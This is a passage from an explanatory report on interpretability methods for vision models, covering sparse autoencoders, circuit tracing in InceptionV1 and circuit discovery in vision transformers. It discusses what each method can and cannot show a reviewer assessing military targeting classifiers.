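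A reviewer can conclude from the blurring that the classifier depends on something in the marked regions, though a heat map might have led her to the same regions without an autoencoder. She can't conclude that the classifier recognises a 737 by its landing gear, because silencing that feature lowered the score by only 0.073 points. She also can't conclude that it ignores landing gear, because other features might represent it. To test whether the classifier uses landing gear, she could edit it out of the photographs, or silence every feature that activates on it and compare the result with silencing an equally active group chosen at random.

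### Interventions on larger models

Stevens and colleagues, whose method Sharma adapted, worked with stronger models and got more striking interventions. A user marks a patch in an image, and the autoencoder lists the features most active there along with other images that activate them. The user then changes a feature's value, and the rest of the model computes a new output. One step in this procedure is missing from Sharma's. Before changing anything, Stevens and colleagues calculate the reconstruction error e = x − x̂, and afterwards they add it back, so the model receives

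x′ = e + x̂′

where x̂′ is the reconstruction with the changed feature. If the user changes nothing, x′ equals x exactly. Any difference in the output therefore comes from the edited feature and not from the autoencoder's inaccuracy.

The researchers trained a bird classifier on top of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The classifier labelled one photograph a blue jay, but when they suppressed a feature that activates on blue feathers, the label changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a feature for a black necklace changed another label from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace. In both examples the label changed as one would predict from the feature's name. This is much better evidence that the name is right than a drop in score, because a wrong name would probably have led to a wrong prediction.

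A second set of trials used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without any text, with an added layer that labels each region of a scene. Suppressing a sand feature in every patch changed the sand's labels to "earth, ground" and "water" and hardly changed the rest of the picture. Suppressing a car feature removed all the cars from the labels, but also a van, so a reviewer who had named that feature "car" would have learned that the name was too narrow. Suppressing a feature throughout a scene and listing all the objects that vanish would be an easy check on any feature name a contractor supplies.

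All of these are single examples, and the researchers report no success rates. They picked pairs of species that differ mostly in one visible trait, so that removing one feature could plausibly change the label. Their interface lets users raise or lower a feature's value by varying amounts, and a large change might alter a label when removing the feature would not. Anyone using this method in a weapons review should fix the size of the change in advance, apply it to a few hundred images that were not hand-picked, and report how often the predicted label appears.

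Stevens and colleagues found features in CLIP for particular countries. One activates on the Brandenburg Gate, German team uniforms and Oktoberfest scenes but not on other European landmarks, and another does the same for Brazil. They also found an accident feature, which activates on both photographs and cartoons of crashes. In DINOv2, the feature closest to the Brazil one activates most on lamps, and the feature closest to the accident one doesn't respond reliably across visual styles. The researchers attribute the difference to CLIP's training on text.

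This finding would be a reason to check a targeting model built on CLIP for features that respond to flags or regional architecture, which could act as shortcuts. The evidence that DINOv2 lacks country features is weaker, because another autoencoder trained on the same activations might have found one.

### Naming thousands of features

A set of 24,576 features is too large to inspect by hand. The 2025 system SemanticLens offers a way to search them. It uses a model such as CLIP to place each component of a network in a space shared by pictures and words, based on the images that activate the component most. A reviewer can then type "gun barrel" and get the closest components, or compare what the network represents with a list of what it should represent. The SemanticLens paper uses the system to check a melanoma classifier against the signs that dermatologists look for, and to find components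 tied to irrelevant cues.

Unlike with concept tests, a reviewer can search for the components that match nothing on her list and look at those first. But the search has the same weaknesses as top-activating images, which reveal little about moderate activations, and it works only as well as CLIP understands the pictures. CLIP learned from images and captions on the internet, so its grasp of radar returns is doubtful. A component's place in the search results also doesn't show that any decision depends on it.

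Chiaburu and colleagues tested the quality of the names that automatic methods give to sparse features. They trained three kinds of autoencoder on three models (DINOv2, an ordinary vision transformer, and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP), using three image sets, for 27 combinations. For each feature, they took ten strongly activating images, cut each into 16 squares and had a captioning model describe every square. A language model proposed a name based on the captions and activations from five of the images, then predicted each square's activation in the other five and in five random images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

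The autoencoders reconstructed their activations well, with explained variance between 0.89 and 0.99. The feature names predicted activations poorly, with average correlations between 0.02 and 0.43. When the researchers shuffled the captions in one configuration, the correlation fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the score does depend on the captions. In a survey of 16 people covering two features, people's scores and the language model's correlated at 0.62, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. The researchers acknowledge that a low score may reflect vague captions rather than a muddled feature.

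They also compared this score with the usual measures of autoencoder quality and found that most don't agree with one another. Their sparser codes tended to have more overlapping directions, although the theory behind the method predicts that sparse codes and nearly perpendicular directions occur together. A contractor who reports a good score on one measure has therefore said little about how the autoencoder does on the others.

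### Whether the features belong to the model

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers have built artificial data with known features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated each activation by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. In the more realistic version, some directions appeared often and most appeared rarely. They tested four types of autoencoder, each with as many features as there were true directions, and all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

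Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. This is a problem for a weapons reviewer, who worries most about the rare ones. A feature for Red Cross markings could be missing because the markings are rare in the training images, even if the model represents them.

The same researchers then moved to real language models and asked how good an autoencoder looks if part of it never learns. They fixed the decoder directions, or the encoder weights, at random values, or let the directions move only slightly from a random start, and trained the remaining parts. On the standard measures these crippled versions came close to the fully trained ones:

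| Measure | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The experiment shows that a developer can get good scores without having found the model's features, so good scores aren't proof that the developer found them. The trained features may still be meaningful. A reviewer can ask for the same tests on an autoencoder with frozen random parts, and give weight only to results that clearly beat it. This check takes little effort and would also work for vision models.

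### A second run, a different list

The features an autoencoder learns depend on the random weights it starts training with. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a language model, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30 per cent of the features were shared across runs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the learned features are a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

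Sparse autoencoders trained on vision models also learn different features from one run to the next. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained each type of autoencoder four times. They paired the features of two runs to maximise the average cosine similarity, which would be 1 if the runs had learned identical features. On DINOv2, TopK autoencoders scored 0.54 and plain autoencoders with a sparsity penalty scored 0.71. For example, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no good counterpart in another, where the closest match had a similarity of 0.58.

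Suppose two investigators each train an autoencoder on the same drone model to explain why it marked a bus as an armoured vehicle. One may report a feature for "boxy outline" and the other a feature for "row of dark openings", and both autoencoders might reconstruct the model's activations equally well.

According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), Leask and colleagues (2025) showed that features also vary with how many of them a developer allows, and argued that they are not basic units of analysis. A small autoencoder might have one feature for wheeled vehicles where a larger one has separate features for trucks, jeeps and trailers. Hu and colleagues therefore describe mechanisms stated in terms of such features as underdetermined, meaning that the evidence fits more than one mechanism.

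Fel and colleagues proposed a remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, in which each feature's direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with positive weights that add up to one. To reduce computation, they first condense the data to 32,000 typical points by grouping similar activations. A relaxed version allows each direction to differ slightly from such an average. On DINOv2, the relaxed version scored 0.93 for agreement between runs and explained 89.3 per cent of the variance, against 89.5 per cent for TopK. It also found some features that few reviewers would have listed, including one that activates on barbers but not on their customers and one for the shadows of dogs, a kind of feature that would be useful to know about in a targeting model.

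The gain in stability may come from the runs' shared starting point. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that every archetypal run starts from the same 32,000 points and hence from the same directions, so agreement after training doesn't show that independent runs converge. On DINOv2 they measured the distance between runs, where 0 means identical. It was 0.433 for an ordinary autoencoder, 0.243 for the archetypal one and 0.068 for an ordinary one that always started from the same fixed directions. The shared start alone thus made runs more alike than the archetypal constraint did. When they gave archetypal runs different starts on a small language model, those runs converged more slowly than ordinary ones.

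Brzozowski and Chung also found that the similarity measure can exaggerate agreement. If all activations lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, any two of them look similar when measured from zero. Subtracting the average removes this effect, and doing so reduced the average similarity for the DINOv2 starting points from 0.298 to about zero. These findings don't affect Fel and colleagues' other results, such as better recovery of the separate objects in artificial collages, and Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether the method has other benefits.

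A contractor could easily use the same random starting point for every run and then truthfully report that the features are perfectly reproducible. That result would not show whether the features depend on the starting point, so a buyer should ask for runs with different ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a more hopeful account of what differs between runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but few features were near that average. Many reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Silencing a given number of the recurring features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than silencing four times as many of the unstable ones.

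The unstable features weren't random either, because as a group they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. Each run divided that region along different directions. So a claim about one unstable feature may fail in the next run even when a claim about the whole group would hold.

Gerasimov and colleagues also used this finding to develop a remedy. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new autoencoder with the features that recurred most. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. A reviewer can more simply train five autoencoders with different initializations and sizes, and report only the features that appear in most of them. The evidence that recurring features matter more comes from language models, so she would have to check this on her own model by silencing those features.

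### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even a stable list of features is incomplete, because the reconstruction x̂ never exactly equals x. The missing part can strongly affect the model's output even if it accounts for little of the variance. Suppose the activations vary by about 10 along one direction and by about 1 along another, and these directions have weights of 0.1 and 5 in the "tank" logit. The first direction then moves the logit by about 1 and the second by about 5. An autoencoder that reproduces only the first direction explains 99 per cent of the variance in the activations but misses most of the variation in the logit. On DINOv2, the autoencoders that Fel and colleagues tested left between 10 and 16 per cent of the variance unexplained.

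Stevens and colleagues add the reconstruction error back so that an experiment on one feature measures only the effect of changing that feature. But the model then still uses everything the autoencoder missed, and a reviewer who sees only such experiments can't know how much of the decision depends on it. She needs a second test that replaces the activations with the reconstruction and leaves the error out. If 3 per cent of the labels change, the listed features can't account for the model's decisions on those images. She should look at those images before reading any feature's name, and repeat the test on images from new conditions, since an autoencoder trained on summer photographs probably has no feature for snow.

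## Tracing circuits in convolutional networks

Even a perfect list of features doesn't explain how a model computes one feature from another. That takes reading the weights. The fullest attempt to do this for an image classifier is still the series of articles on InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) that a team at OpenAI led by Chris Olah published in the online journal Distill in 2020 and 2021. The team looked for circuits that a person could read directly from the weights, and much of the later research on circuits builds on their work.

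Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compares tracing circuits to reading a program whose variable definitions have all been replaced with question marks. He first tries to understand all the units, then the weights that connect them. First-layer weights are easy to read because they multiply pixels. A weight in a deeper layer multiplies another unit's output, so a reader cannot interpret a value of 0.3 without knowing what the units at both ends respond to.

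### Ten units that respond to curves

The team focused on ten units in the fifth of the network's twelve stages. Each responds to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels at a different orientation, and together they cover all 360 degrees. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that these units detect curves, four based on what the units respond to and three based on the weights.

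In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found that feature visualization produced curves for all ten units, even when they rewarded the algorithm for producing varied images. They then sampled real photographs from across one unit's whole range of activations, most of which a display of the nine top images leaves out. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. His labels matched the activations well. Strong activations went with clear curves, and weak ones with curves that were too flat or slightly turned.

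The unit is active in only 11 per cent of cases, and then usually weakly. To allow for this, the researchers weighted each activation level by how often it occurs. On that measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the unit's total output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. When they traced which earlier units had caused the puzzling activations, they often found faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The same tracing showed that the unit responds to curves rather than to clocks, which appear in many of the photographs that activate it most.

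The researchers couldn't rule out every other explanation with photographs alone, so they also drew test images. Curves in a unit's preferred orientation raised its activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above average, while colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles produced weaker responses. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one unit, that unit's activation gradually fell and the unit for the next orientation became more active.

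The drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in a curve could move a unit's activation by several standard deviations, and Cammarata and colleagues call the units "fragile and non-robust". So even if a description of what a unit detects is correct, the unit may not detect it reliably, which matters if an enemy can alter the image.

### How the weights build a curve

InceptionV1 detects curves in stages. Units in the first layer respond to edges, and units in the second layer do too, but are less sensitive to an edge's exact position or which side is dark. Units in the third layer respond to short lines and tiny curves, and those in the fourth to larger curves, though less selectively. The ten curve detectors combine these early curves and lines.

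Because a convolution slides over the image, an early curve unit connects to a later one through a grid of weights, in this case five by five, with one for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that if the two units have the same orientation, the large positive weights trace the curve. If the early unit has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

As an invented example, suppose an arch passes through five positions of the grid, and at each one the early unit for arches has a weight of +1 and the early unit for upside-down arches has a weight of −1. A clear arch activates the arch unit at 0.8 in all five positions, so the total is 4.0. An upside-down arch gives −4.0, which becomes 0. A straight line might activate both early units at 0.2 everywhere, so their contributions cancel. If a post hides one-fifth of the arch, the total is still 3.2.

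Turning a curve unit's grid of weights by 90 degrees, and connecting it to early units that are also turned by 90 degrees, gives the weights for a curve turned by 90 degrees. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) shows this for four curve units, chosen for their especially clean weights. The same is true of units for lines and for boundaries between textures. This saves much work, because a person who understands one curve unit roughly understands all ten.

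The symmetry is imperfect because the ten units are unevenly spaced in orientation. Units that respond to curves in two different orientations partly fill the gaps. Researchers later trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers of InceptionV1 and found further curve features that fill more of the gaps. Nobody had noticed these features by studying single units, even though this was the part of the network that people had examined most carefully.

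The weights leading out of the curve units provide another check. Units in the next stages that respond to circles, spirals and rounded surfaces take input from the curve units in the expected pattern. A circle unit, for example, should receive input from a differently oriented curve on each side.

### A replacement written by hand

The last of the seven arguments is the strongest. Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of units in an empty network, over five layers from edge detectors up to curves. He worked from his understanding of the algorithm and didn't copy the trained values. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2021) compared the artificial curve units with the trained ones on drawn curves and found that they responded in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations. The circuit involves around 50,000 parameters. The artificial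 units were less robust than the trained ones to variations in colour and texture.

Somebody with a badly mistaken idea of how the network detects curves would probably have failed to build a working copy. But the copy reproduces only ten units' responses to drawings, and only approximately. Measuring how much of the classifier's behaviour it recovers requires replacing the natural units with the artificial ones, running the whole network on ordinary photographs and counting how many labels stay the same. Many labels could change even if the copy closely matches the natural units on drawings, so a contractor who offers a similar reconstruction of part of a targeting model should report this count.

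The copy also shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but not that the network does nothing else. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the curve units have many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. They also can't rule out that a rare second kind of image activates the units, though they saw no sign of one.

### Dog heads and cars

The team also traced some circuits for objects such as dogs and cars, which resemble tanks more than curves do. One circuit spans four layers and recognises dog heads. The network has separate groups of units for heads facing left and right, and each group suppresses the other. A later unit combines both and responds to a dog's head facing either way. When the researchers removed a unit for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This is evidence that the network depends on that unit, and the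 affected images were the ones predicted from the circuit.

Of the circuits the team explained, the car circuit comes closest to a vehicle recogniser. A unit in the eighth stage responds to cars, and Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes how the weights define a car in terms of earlier units for windows, wheels and car bodies. The weights favour windows at the top of the area the unit covers and wheels at the bottom.

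Suppose, again with invented numbers, that windows have a weight of +2 in the upper half and −1 in the lower half, that wheels have the reverse, and that a car body has +1 anywhere. A car on its wheels scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A car on its roof scores −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which becomes 0. The real weights are messier, but people asking for mechanistic transparency want this sort of account because it lets a reviewer predict failures. For instance, a car photographed from directly above has no visible wheels, so this unit should respond to it weakly. A few dozen overhead photographs could test this prediction, but a test engineer working only from street-level pictures would have had no reason to try them.

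### Where the car goes next

The network has a unit that responds only to cars, but the next layer has no such unit and spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues took this as evidence of superposition, because the network had already isolated the car feature before mixing it with others. They think this mixing does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

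A network could have three units that respond to a dog facing left, a dog facing right and a dog facing the camera. Each outputs 1 for its own kind of dog and 0.6 for any car. A later unit recovers the car feature by adding the three outputs and subtracting 1, with negative totals set to zero. A car gives 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, and a single dog gives 1 − 1 = 0. But three dogs facing in the three directions would give 3 − 1 = 2, a stronger car signal than a car produces.

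Someone who labels the three units "dog" and then reads this little network's weights sees three dog units, each with a weight of +1, feeding a unit that responds to cars. She could take any one of these weights to mean that dogs are evidence for cars. To understand it, she needs to know that every dog unit also responds to cars, how strongly it does, and what the other two units are doing. The weaker response to cars is easy to miss in top-activating images, and if she misses it, she can't work out the mechanism.

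A connection is harder to interpret when the units at both ends are polysemantic. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections, which nobody can examine separately. The weight might serve only one of the 25, while other units cancel the effects of the rest.

Sparse autoencoders have split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic units into simpler parts, but only in the early layers, well before the network spreads the car feature across units. Olah argued in his 2023 talk that until researchers understand how a network arranges its features in superposition, the network could always show unknown behaviours without warning. In a targeting model, the feature for an armoured vehicle could share units with features for farm buildings, and the list of weights wouldn't reveal which images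 cause confusion.

### How much of the network this explains

The table lists the team's own estimate of its coverage, from Olah's 2020 slides, alongside the number of units and parameters the team examined in depth.

| What was covered | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Units the team understood "quite well" | about 3,000 of about 10,000 | 30% |
| The same, in the first five stages only | about 845 of 1,056 | 80% |
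| The same, in the rest of the network | about 2,150 of about 8,950 | 24% |
| Curve units and high-low frequency units | 25 of about 10,000 | 0.25% |
| Parameters in the curve circuit | about 50,000 of 6.8 million | 0.7% |

The third row is calculated from the first two and assumes that "early vision" on Olah's slide means the first five stages. Other researchers count about 7,000 units in the same network, presumably because they leave some layers out, and using their count would raise the overall share to 43 per cent. "Quite well" is the team's own judgement, and the team devoted a whole article to some of these units but a few minutes to others.

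*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes the other family that the team studied in detail, fifteen units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth colour on the other. This helps to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Nobody had expected such units, so the method can find features that people wouldn't have guessed in advance. That is encouraging for a reviewer who worries about cues she hasn't thought of.

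Studying units in depth takes a long time. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the ten curve units, but they spent months. If one person took three months for every ten units, a network of 10,000 units would take 250 years. At five minutes per unit, it would take about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work. These are rough bounds, since units come in families and people get faster, but they show how strongly the time required depends on the standard of evidence. Five minutes per unit isn't enough for a weapon, because the work would consist mostly of looking at the kinds of pictures that people misread.

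Some of the effort may carry over from one network to another. The team found curve units in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, though Olah and colleagues call their evidence for such similarities anecdotal. Less would carry over in later layers, where features depend more on what the network learned to classify.

Most of the path from pixels to label remains unexplained. The curve circuit runs from the pixels to the fifth stage, and the dog and car circuits cover isolated sections in the middle of the network. None of them reaches the logit for a class, so the team could not say for any photograph why InceptionV1 gave it one label out of a thousand. Olah states in his slides that no human being understands any non-trivial neural network, and he challenges the field to fully understand one. In 2023 he compared the difficulty to that of reverse engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a large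 operating system, without any prior knowledge of it, which he thinks is very hard but perhaps possible.

### Letting software find the circuit

Because tracing circuits took so much labour, other researchers have automated the search. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) uses one approach, pruning, and follows the example of the InceptionV1 articles. The researcher chooses a unit, and an algorithm removes the connections that matter least to it while trying to preserve its responses. The remaining connections are the circuit.

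*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram et al., 2024) starts from a concept instead. The user supplies a few example images, and the method traces which units in successive layers have activations that depend on one another. The paper reports that changing the extracted circuits affects the model's output, and that editing such circuits can defend large models against some adversarial attacks. The method saves a great deal of work, but as with TCAV, a person must still choose the concept.

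The conference abstract *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes pruning a network separately for each object category and scoring how well the remaining circuit could perform the original output unit's function. With a median of 5 per cent of the connections left, the circuits reached 85 per cent of the full network's score.

Reducing a network to 5 per cent of its connections would still leave 160,000 of them in a model as small as YOLOv8n. Automated methods find where the computation happens, but researchers must still carry out Olah's two steps on the smaller network.

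More surprisingly, the abstract reports that the score at first rose as the researchers removed connections. It peaked at 188 per cent of the full network's score, with a median of 13.3 per cent of the connections left. The researchers suspect that the full network uses negative weights to decide between competing categories, and that pruning removes this competition.

If a circuit is meant to reproduce the full network's behavior, a reviewer should treat one that outscores the network as unfaithful, just like one that falls short. Suppose the full network scores 0.40 and the circuit scores 0.75. The circuit is a much better classifier, but it misses the network's score by 0.35 because it lacks connections that the network uses to decide. In a tank detector, those connections might lower the tank score when the vehicle has a tractor's cab, and an investigator who studied only the pruned circuit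 would wrongly conclude that the model can't tell tanks from tractors.

The circuits for different categories also shared anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 99 per cent of their connections. When two circuits share nearly all their connections, repairing one risks damaging the other. If "truck" and "tank" overlapped this much, a developer who edited the "truck" circuit to remove a shortcut would have to retest "tank" as well.

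### Whether AI agents could do the rest

Automated methods return a set of connections, and a person still has to work out what those connections compute. AI agents might take over some of that work. Agents such as OpenMAIA already attempt the first of Olah's two steps by labeling single units. To trace a circuit, an agent would also have to explain the weights between units and show that its explanation is right.

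Circuit work has an advantage over labelling because its results can be scored. Olah and colleagues note that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict how editing its weights will change its behaviour. An agent could make thousands of these predictions, and software could check them all without a human judge. The agent could also write a replacement for the circuit, as Olah did in Python, and compare its outputs with those of the original. A buyer told that an agent has explained a model should ask for the results of both tests, run on images and edits that the agent didn't choose.

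If agents pass such tests, computing costs would replace the 250 years of work, and the objection that tracing a whole network is impractical would lose most of its force. But the car feature would still be spread across the dog units, and more labour helps with that only if the agents, or the people directing them, can first recover the features that the network has mixed together. The InceptionV1 team didn't manage this in thousands of hours.

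## Tracing circuits in vision transformers

Researchers could read circuits from InceptionV1's weights because a weight in a convolutional network links the same two units on every image. A vision transformer has fewer such fixed links, because its attention weights change with each image and any later component can read from the residual stream. For transformers, researchers therefore rely more on experiments that alter what one component receives from another and measure the effect on the score.

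### Searching edge by edge

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer et al., 2026) presents Vi-CD, a method that searches for circuits in vision transformers. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. Edges connect each node to the later nodes that receive its output, and a circuit is a subset of these edges. Earlier searches in vision models mostly selected units rather than edges, which shows where information is but not where it goes.

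A base vision transformer has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. If every head counts as a separate receiver, the computational graph has about 11,600 edges. Żukowska and colleagues give all the heads in a layer one shared entry point, which reduces the number to about 2,000. This saves much computing, but the resulting circuit can show only that, for example, a head in layer 2 feeds the attention in layer 5, not which of the twelve heads there uses the information.

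To find the circuit for one class, such as zebra, they take these steps:

1. Collect 128 photographs of zebras that the model labels correctly.
2. Make a second version of each, in which software has cut out the zebra and filled the gap with plausible scenery. This is called inpainting.
3. Run both versions through the model and store what every component outputs.
4. Pick one edge. In the run on the original photograph, replace what passes along that edge with the value from the inpainted version, and measure how much the zebra logit changes.
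5. If the change is below a threshold, keep the replacement, which removes the edge from the circuit. Otherwise restore the original value and keep the edge.
6. Go on to the next edge, with all earlier removals still in force.

At any point in the search, a component v receives

input to v = Σ over earlier components u of [ i·r(u, x) + (1 − i)·r(u, x̃) ]

where r(u, x) is the output of u on the original photograph x, r(u, x̃) is its output on the inpainted version, and i is 1 if the edge from u to v is still in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. The researchers set the threshold separately for each class, so that the circuit keeps more than 80 per cent of the model's performance.

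In the base vision transformer, Vi-CD found circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the edges, or about 200, that were almost as accurate as the full model. The best competing method, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, needed roughly ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. Vi-CD is slower because it tests every edge at least once, but this matters less for the small models that fit on a drone.

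The accuracy figure does not measure false alarms, because every test image belongs to the class whose circuit is being tested. A circuit that labelled every animal a zebra would score 100 per cent. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits for two classes, and they report that the merged circuit can distinguish the classes. A reviewer with a "tank" circuit should also run it on images of tractors and trucks and check whether it raises the same false alarms as the full model.

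### What inpainting leaves in the picture

Vi-CD compares a photograph with a copy in which the object is inpainted out and the background is unchanged, and it keeps only the edges whose signals differ between the two. Suppose a classifier's score for "transport aircraft" gets 2 points from the wings and 3 from the runway. The runway appears in both versions, so the edge that carries its signal contributes 3 points in both. Swapping one value for the other changes nothing, so the search discards the edge.

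The remaining circuit contains only the wings, and it passes the accuracy test. The discarded edges still carry activations from the inpainted image, which include the runway's 3 points, so the total is 5, as in the full model. A circuit with 10 per cent of the edges therefore reproduces the model's decisions only with the help of whatever background information the other 90 per cent carry. The method would also approve the invented model that recognises tanks partly by snow.

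Żukowska and colleagues chose this design to find circuits that reflect the object and not its surroundings. That makes sense for studying how a model represents zebras, but a weapons reviewer most needs to know whether the model relies on the surroundings, and this design hides that. The inpainting may also leave cues outside the vehicle's outline, such as its shadow or tracks in the mud.

She could reverse the pairs by keeping the vehicle and replacing the background. The search would then keep the edges that carry information about the background, and she could count how many labels change when she patches them. Another experiment in the same paper shows that the method works with any pair of images that differ in only one respect.

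### Words written on photographs

CLIP is known to be vulnerable to typographic attacks. If somebody writes "orange" across a photograph of a dog, the model may label the picture an orange. Żukowska and colleagues tested 29 words on an open version of CLIP. "Orange" in large letters produced the wrong label 56.5 per cent of the time, while "projectile" never did. They then searched for circuits for 13 of the words that caused mislabelling.

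For this search they paired each photograph that had a word on it with the same photograph without the word. The two differ only in the writing, so the search keeps the edges that carry it. For each component in the circuit, the researchers calculated v, the average difference between its activations with and without the writing. When the model later processes a new image, they remove this direction from the component's activations h:

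new h = h − α·max(0, c)·v, where c = (h·v) ÷ (v·v)

The number c measures how far the activations point along v, and α sets the strength of the correction. If v is (1, 0), h is (3, 1) and α is 1, then c is 3 and the new activations are (0, 1). If h is (−2, 1), then c is negative and the activations stay the same.

| Writing | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy on clean photographs, before and after | Accuracy on attacked photographs, before and after |
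|---|---|---|---|
| One large text | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
| Many small texts | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
| Text around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

The researchers report results at the correction strength that cuts attack success by 90 per cent, so the low figures after the correction largely reflect that choice. The loss of ordinary accuracy is more informative. It was just over one percentage point for writing on the picture and seven for writing around the border. When they applied the same correction to an equal number of edges outside the circuit, attack success didn't fall until the model's accuracy had dropped badly. This is good evidence that CLIP's mistakes depend on the edges they found.

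A military user of a CLIP-based model still wouldn't know whether a correction based on a circuit found with "orange" would also work for "ambulance", because the results are listed word by word. A correction that makes the model ignore writing might also make it ignore the word "ambulance" on a real ambulance.

A further experiment, with circuits for rifles and revolvers, shows how much the control matters. It used a benchmark that adds words for dangerous things to captions and measures how often CLIP matches a harmless picture with an altered caption. Correcting the edges of the rifle circuit lowered this rate from 11.7 to 4.9 per cent, but correcting the same number of random edges lowered it to 8.8 per cent. About two-fifths of the improvement therefore did not depend on the particular circuit. A contractor who reported only the result for the rifle circuit would overstate what the circuit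 explains.

### A feature for graffiti

Researchers can also expose a model's reliance on the background without inpainted images, by comparing each activation with its usual value. Kim, Kim and colleagues did this in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), using sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer of three vision transformers. They labelled 6,600 of the resulting features by hand.

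To explain the label on one image, they begin at the last layer and select the few features that most affect the class's logit. They then move back one layer, select the features that most affect those, and continue to the start of the network. They estimate the effect of an earlier feature u through a later feature d as

effect = (change in the logit per unit of d) × (change in d per unit of u) × (u − median of u)

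where the median is over the whole dataset. Some of the circuits resemble those in InceptionV1. In one, features for colour contrast combine into lines and the lines into curves, even though the two kinds of network are built very differently.

On the ordinary vision transformer, these circuits averaged 94.1 per cent for faithfulness across circuit sizes, compared with 61.4 per cent for circuits made of single neurons. On CLIP they scored 82.3 per cent. Kim and colleagues also removed each circuit and measured how much of the model's score was lost. The ordinary transformer lost 99.6 per cent, but it lost 78.1 per cent when randomly chosen features were removed, so this test does little to distinguish good circuits from bad ones.

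The researchers then looked at seven ImageNet classes that others had linked to shortcuts. For example, many freight cars in ImageNet have graffiti on them. The circuit for one photograph of a freight car, which had only three features per layer, included features for containers, wheels and graffiti. The researchers silenced the graffiti feature and the shortcut feature in each of the other classes, then tested the model on images that show the real object and images that show only the shortcut, such as graffiti on a wall.

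The measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen image of the real object scores higher than a randomly chosen image with only the shortcut. It rose from 0.854 to 0.904, which means about a third fewer pairs were ranked wrongly, while accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent. An existing method that analyses all the training images for each class reached 0.917, only slightly higher than this result from a single image and a single feature.

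This experiment is closer to a weapons review than most circuit research because the researchers found a cue the model shouldn't rely on, removed it and measured the improvement. But they knew which classes had shortcuts and chose images that contained them. Finding an unsuspected shortcut is harder, although a circuit with three features per layer has only about three dozen features for a reviewer to examine.

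She should also choose reference images that show many kinds of terrain. If more than half of them show sand, the median of a sand feature will be close to its value on a typical desert photograph. The last term of the formula will then be close to zero, and the sand feature will drop out of the circuit however much the model relies on it. Kim and colleagues also average each feature over all the patches, which makes the circuits readable but removes any record of whether the turret was on the vehicle or beside it.

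### Different photographs, different circuits

Żukowska and colleagues searched for each class's circuit 20 times, using a different sample of 128 photographs for each search, and got a different circuit each time. Circuits for the same class had Jaccard similarities between 0.6 and 0.8. The Jaccard similarity is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

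These numbers sound low, but they translate into a larger shared portion of each circuit. If two circuits are the same size and have similarity J, the share of each circuit's edges that also appears in the other is

2J ÷ (1 + J)

which is 75 per cent for J = 0.6 and 89 per cent for J = 0.8. Two circuits of 200 edges would have between 150 and 178 in common. So between a ninth and a quarter of the edges that a contractor shows a buyer might not appear if somebody repeated the search with other photographs of the same thing.

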